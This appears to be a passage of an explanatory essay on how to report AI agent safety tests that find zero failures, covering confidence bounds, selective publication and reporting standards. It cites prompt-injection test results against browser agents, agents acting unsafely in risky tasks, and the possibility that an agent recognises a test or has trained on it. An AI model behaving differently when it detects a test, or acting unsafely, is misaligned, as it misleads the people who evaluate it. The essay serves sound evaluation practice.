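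Kaur describes the suites as several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic harms. The gap is smaller than that at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, where the required 29,956 trials are 14 times the size of the largest suite and 120 times that of the smallest. At 1 in 100,000, the smallest suite would have to be about 1,200 times as large.

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one, which takes more data than putting an upper bound on one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that testers would need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A test using AdvBench would have a 23% chance of detecting it. In Anthropic's browser test with auto mode, attacks succeeded against the older Opus 4.8 in 1 of 129 scenarios and against Opus 5 in none, which is negligible evidence that Opus 5 is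 safer in that setting.

Kaur also reviewed nine documents from leading developers, dated from 2023 to May 2025, and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents included information on how strongly the trials were related. Kaur calls the review preliminary. Anthropic reports the browser results for Opus 5 more fully, giving the number of scenarios, the number of attempts at each and both success rates. But according to VentureBeat, Google's model card for Gemini 3 compares the model's safety with that of earlier models without giving absolute success rates for attacks.

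### What small tests are good for

Kaur points out that safety benchmarks have exposed real weaknesses and led to improvements. A small test is very good at finding common failures. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found unsafe behaviour in 49% to 73% of the tasks in which an agent reached the risky point, depending on the model. Even the best of these models would have only about a 0.1% chance of getting through ten such tasks without a failure, so a developer could have found the problem with a few dozen tasks.

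Small tests can also show whether a fix works, as long as the improvement is large. Auto mode cut the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 81 to 1, a drop large enough to show that it helped without testing thousands of scenarios. In an earlier browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that improved safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks from 7.6% to 1.4%. Each figure came from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, enough to measure the remaining success rate as well as the change.

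This defence supports claims such as "the agent no longer makes this common mistake" or "this safeguard stops most of these attacks", but not the claim that a failure is rare enough for an agent with millions of users. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass all 129 browser scenarios 99% of the time, yet would still fail about 100 times in a million such tasks.

Developers may reply that they don't rely on any single test. Anthropic's case for Opus 5 also draws on monitoring, automated audits and studies of the model's internal workings. Other evidence can make up for a small test, but only if it concerns the same failure. An access control that blocks deletions is good evidence about wrongful deletions. Nine more tests of 100 trials each, all with no failures, would not lower the 3% bound on deletions if each tested for a different kind of harm.

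### When only clean results are published

Readers usually see only the tests that someone chose to publish. Suppose 100 teams each test an agent that fails in 1% of runs, and each team does 200 runs. About 13 teams will see no failures. If only those 13 publish, a reader who pools their 2,600 runs will calculate an upper bound of 0.12% on the failure rate. The true rate is more than eight times as high, even though every published count is accurate.

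The same thing can happen within one company that runs many tests and publishes only the best results. If the unsuccessful tests stay private, readers don't know how many tests there were, so they can't apply the Bonferroni correction.

Testers can also select results in less obvious ways, by choosing the setting, the set of rules or when to measure. Yang (2026) is unusually open about this in *AgentTrust*, which describes a program that checks an agent's actions before they take effect and decides whether to block them. On 300 test scenarios, the program gave the right verdict 95% of the time, or 97% with four extra rules that recognise made-up web addresses used in the test. Yang uses the lower figure as the main result because the extra rules would be no use in practice. For another 630 scenarios, Yang reports 96.7% but warns that this was after patching the rules, so the score doesn't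 show how the program would do on new scenarios.

Developers can also keep citing a test after it has become too easy. Anthropic, by contrast, dropped an older prompt-injection benchmark because its models were scoring at or near the maximum. On the harder replacement, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5.

Kaur proposes that developers register the kinds of harm they will test for, the failure rates they want to detect, the sampling method and the criteria for release before they make that decision. The register has to be public so that readers can notice if a planned test's result is never published. It also has to include the tests the developer expects to go badly, since a register of only easy tests would produce the same run of zeros.

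## How to report a result of zero failures

A test of ten runs and a test of 10,000 runs can both end in "0% unsafe behaviour", so a report has to let readers tell them apart. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use a pass or failure rate as their main or only measure, typically without a confidence interval. A developer that publishes only the percentage has a reason to keep its tests small, because fewer runs give the agent fewer chances to fail. Having to publish an upper bound on the failure rate as well would weaken that incentive, because when no failures are observed, fewer runs give a higher bound.

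### The minimum a report should contain

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The failure, as the testers defined it before the test | Testers drop a borderline run afterwards, or readers assume the result covers other harms |
| The trial: a run, a task or a whole attack campaign | 100 probes from one campaign pass for 100 trials |
| Exact counts of failures and trials, including unusable runs | One failure in 300 rounds to 0%, or crashed runs count as safe ones |
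| Runs per task | Repeats of a few tasks look like a broad test |
| The upper bound, its confidence level and whether it is one-sided | Readers take the failure rate to be zero, or compare bounds of different kinds |
| A second bound that allows for related runs | The bound is too low because failures cluster |
| The grader's sensitivity, with the number of planted failures | Failures that the grader missed count as successes |
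| The result for a system known to fail | Tasks that can't provoke the failure make any agent look safe |
| Where the tasks came from | Readers apply the bound to users or attackers that the test left out |
| The agent's version, tools, settings and safeguards | Readers carry the bound over to a new version or to riskier settings |
| The stopping rule and all earlier tests | A lucky streak or a third attempt looks like a first test |
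| The claim that the result supports | Readers conclude that the agent cannot fail |

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) recommends that testers account for unusable runs by publishing how many cases they scheduled, how many passed each check and how many they scored, along with the rules that connect these numbers.

Kaur offers a longer template with 22 fields, which a developer fills in once for each model and kind of harm. According to Kaur, laboratories already hold the data for all of them. That is true of the counts and the agent's settings, but several fields need new work:

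- **The correlation between related runs.** Kaur lets developers estimate it from the test itself, but a test with no failures can't supply it.
- **The two elicitation rates.** Measuring them takes one system known to be unsafe and another known to be acceptably safe. Two more fields, the evidence per trial and the total likelihood ratio, depend on these rates.
- **The distance between the test and each kind of real use.** For hostile use, Kaur knows of no public collection of real attacks to compare with.
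- **Whether the failure is too rare to test for.** The developer has to guess at a rate that nobody has measured.

A developer that can't fill in one of these fields should write "not measured", so that readers don't assume somebody checked.

### Rewriting "the agent showed 0% unsafe behaviour"

Suppose this sentence is all the company publishes about its file-tidying agent. A full version might read:

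> The company tested version 3.2 of its file agent on 200 tasks and found no failures. A failure was any file that the agent deleted or emptied although its owner had marked it to keep. The testers picked 40 shared folders at random, weighted by use, and five staff requests from October for each folder. They ran each task once, on a fresh copy of the folder, with full access and no human approval. The grader, a script that compares file contents, caught all 20 failures that the testers had planted in copies of clean runs. Version 3.1 failed on 14 of the same 200 tasks. The one-sided 95% upper bound on version 3.2's failure rate is 2.2% if the tasks are independent, and 2.6% if failures cluster by folder as they did for version 3.1, with a correlation of 0.1. Both figures allow for failures that the grader may miss. The company chose the 200 tasks and a limit of 3% before the test, excluded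 no runs and had not tested version 3.2 before. The result supports a failure rate below 3% for ordinary requests in the shared folders. It does not cover instructions planted by an attacker, or later versions.

If there is room for only one sentence, the company could write one that readers can check, such as "The agent did not wrongly delete any files in 200 typical tasks, which rules out a failure rate above 3% on such tasks at 95% confidence."

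Yu and colleagues advise describing the share of failures in a test with terms such as "observed frequency" rather than as a "probability" of unsafe behaviour, because a test measures resistance to particular prompts. They also suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by the share of real queries that are harmful. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm in one benchmark. Such requests make up about 5 in 10,000 real queries, so about one in 100,000 queries would be a self-harm request that the model does not refuse.

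For a model that refused every test prompt, this formula gives zero however common the requests are. The developer should instead use the upper bound on the failure rate. With 200 prompts and no failures, the result would be up to about 7 failures per million queries.

### A published zero with a limit set in advance

Zhu and Chang built an automated evaluator that looks for faults in a simulated decision-making system by comparing the system's current behaviour with a healthy reference. To measure how often the evaluator raises false alarms, they ran it on 20 parts of the system in which they had planted no fault, and it raised a stable false alarm in none of them. They reported a one-sided 95% upper limit of 13.9% and compared it with a tolerance of 20% that they had fixed before the test.

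Zhu and Chang also chose their trials carefully, basing their claim on the 20 parts because results from the same part are related. Dividing the results further, by the level of demand on the system, gives 0 false alarms in 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%. Counting each of the about 3.5 million simulated episodes as a trial would have made the limit look tiny.

A single false alarm would have raised the upper limit to 21.6%, and the evaluator would have missed its target. If the researchers had not fixed a tolerance in advance, they could have called either result acceptable.

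For each kind of result, Zhu and Chang also list a conclusion that readers must not draw. For this result, readers must not conclude that the evaluator has a false-alarm rate of 5%, because that confuses the confidence level with the rate. Zhu and Chang present their 20% tolerance as a choice for this experiment only, and it would be far too loose for most agent failures.

### Separate labels for "no finding" and "too little data"

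A safety report may list 20 kinds of harm with "no failures found" beside each. If the developer ran 3,000 trials for one of them and 30 for another, the upper bounds on the failure rate are 0.1% and 9.5%, but the entries look the same. The developer may be ready to release the agent based on the first result, but needs more testing or other evidence for the second.

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, propose the labels "finding", "no finding" and "uninformative" for a similar problem in content moderation. They compare the share of removed posts that a platform restores after an appeal with the maximum error rate it has promised. Suppose the platform promises at most 3% errors, but users can appeal only 2% of removals. Even if every appeal succeeded, the platform would restore at most 2% of removed posts. The comparison could not reveal a broken promise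 however bad the moderation was, so its result is "uninformative".

The company would be in the same position if it tested for a limit of 1 in 1,000 with 200 runs. The best possible result is an upper bound of 1.49%, which is 15 times the limit. For agents, a report could use these labels:

- **Failure found**, with the count and the upper bound.
- **No failure found, limit supported**, when the upper bound is below the limit.
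- **No failure found, too little data for this limit**, when the test was too small or most runs never reached the risky step.

The label has to state the limit, because the same 200 runs that are plenty for a limit of 1 in 20 are too few for a much lower one. "Limit supported" is also a stronger conclusion than any in Agarwal and colleagues' method, in which a clean result never shows that moderation is good. An agent test can support a limit because the testers choose the sample themselves instead of waiting for complaints.

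Agarwal and colleagues want the boundary between "no finding" and "uninformative" set before anyone extracts the data. Otherwise a developer could decide, after seeing an embarrassing result, that the test had been too small to count.

Zhu and Chang planned to examine 72 combinations of system part and demand level, but recorded 18 of them as abstentions. In 17, the system had produced too little healthy data for a comparison, and one more dropped out later. They warn that abstentions may concentrate in rarely used parts of a system, so that no test covers failures affecting a few users. A developer should therefore report which situations lacked data as well as how many.

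### Commitments before the test

Kaur's public register of planned tests would let readers see whether a developer changed its aims after seeing the results. For a zero-failure test, the entry should include the exact claim, the number of trials and the number of failures allowed. Anyone could then calculate, before the first run, whether zero failures could support the claim.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation and explain how they measured it, but it does not require them to commit to a target first. Agarwal and colleagues show that, as a result, no published figure can show that a platform missed its target. Platforms also control the sample size and the rules for granting appeals, and Agarwal and colleagues want outsiders to set such parameters in advance.

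Outside bodies could take on two more jobs. The first is to keep *held-out tasks*, which developers can't see before the test and so can't train on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started such a programme, using blind test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, though it initially focuses on models that handle images and text. The second is to judge a test's design. Kaur wants independent evaluators to decide whether the number of trials and the range of situations are enough to support the claim. They can do this before the test, while the developer can still change the design.

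Some claims would cost too much to test, and Kaur asks developers to say so. The company's entry might read: "We cannot afford to show by testing that the agent destroys the production database in fewer than one in a million runs, because that would take about 3 million runs without a failure and cost $6 million. We base this claim on the access control, which an outside engineer has inspected." Readers then know to examine the access control rather than the size of the test.

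### What existing guidance requires

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed with 23 experts, is the closest match to the checklist. It is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Developers who follow it report the number of test items and runs, the exact model version, the active safeguards, a measure of uncertainty and any comparison of an automated grader with people or other graders. They also have to state what result would prove their conclusion wrong and whether they registered this beforehand.

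A reader could calculate a rough upper bound from such a report. But the summary checklist does not specify which measure of uncertainty to report, so a developer who observed no failures could give a standard error of zero. It also has no item for how closely runs are related, or for the share of planted failures that the grader catches.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices published in January 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices on quantifying uncertainty, sharing data and qualifying claims, but mentions no rule for zero counts. The Princeton researchers want the final version to require several runs per task and to cover the worst outcomes as well as the average, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

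NIST's AI 800-3 recommends a more elaborate statistical model for measuring accuracy. Models of this kind still estimate a failure rate of zero when they are fitted in the standard way to a test with no failures.

*Best Practice* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies. It recommends checking whether a test has enough items, keeping questions private, and comparing automated graders with human judgements on a representative sample. It does not cover how to interpret results, tests of agents, attacks by testers, or measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, although a zero-failure safety test of an agent involves most of these.

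The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers models that could pose risks to society as a whole. As the International Network notes, evaluations under the code must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Developers can show internal validity with large enough samples and measures of statistical power, but the code gives these only as examples and allows other methods. Developers may also describe a risk with a word such as "unlikely" instead of a number. They must explain to the regulator why the risk is acceptable and what would undermine that explanation.

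Neither STREAM's checklist nor the EU code specifically requires an upper bound on the failure rate when no failures are observed. One added line would be enough to require anyone reporting zero failures to give the one-sided 95% upper bound and state what counts as a trial.

### Objections to stricter reporting

Most of the checklist costs almost nothing, because the developer already knows how many runs it made and which version it tested. The controls cost more. At $2 a run, the company's 200 tasks cost $400, and running version 3.1 on them costs another $400. Somebody also has to plant the 20 failures.

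None of this requires a developer to run a larger test. A small company can publish 50 runs without a failure and report an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate, as long as it claims no more than that. Cost is a stronger objection for outside evaluators, who often have little money for computing. The International Network calls it an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

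A bound of 2.6% is less precise than it looks, because it depends on assumptions that may be wrong. If all tasks in a folder had the same outcome, the company's bound would be 10.6%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest publishing the *break-even value*, which is how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In their example, a platform promises an error rate of 3% but reverses 47,000 of a million removals. The conclusion that it missed its target holds unless more than 36% of those reversals were mistaken.

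The company's break-even correlation is about 0.18, above which the upper bound exceeds the 3% limit. The company measured a correlation of 0.1 from only 14 failures, so a careful reader may well doubt that the true value is below 0.18, as the claim requires.

This remedy doesn't work for every assumption. If the agent may have recognised the test, or attackers will search for weaknesses, the company may have no sensible range of values to try. It should then say that the bound applies only to the test. Zhu and Chang also warn that passing a safety check can create false assurance, and that people may copy the check's threshold into settings where nobody has validated it. But leaving out the bound doesn't make the assumptions safer, because readers who see only "0%" still rely on them without being told what they are.

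A detailed report could show attackers which attacks nearly worked or what the grader overlooks. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement. The counts and the upper bound can nearly always stay public, since an attacker learns little from knowing that a test had 200 tasks. The grader's sensitivity usually can too, if the report doesn't describe the failures the grader misses.

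Published tasks can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then pass because it has seen them. To avoid this, developers can publish how they chose the tasks but not the tasks. Outside evaluators who run a private test on a developer's servers can also reveal the test to the developer. The EU code bars developers from training on the inputs or outputs of such tests without the evaluator's permission.

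Private tasks make a result harder to check because readers have to trust whoever holds the tasks. This is a reason for someone other than the developer to hold them.
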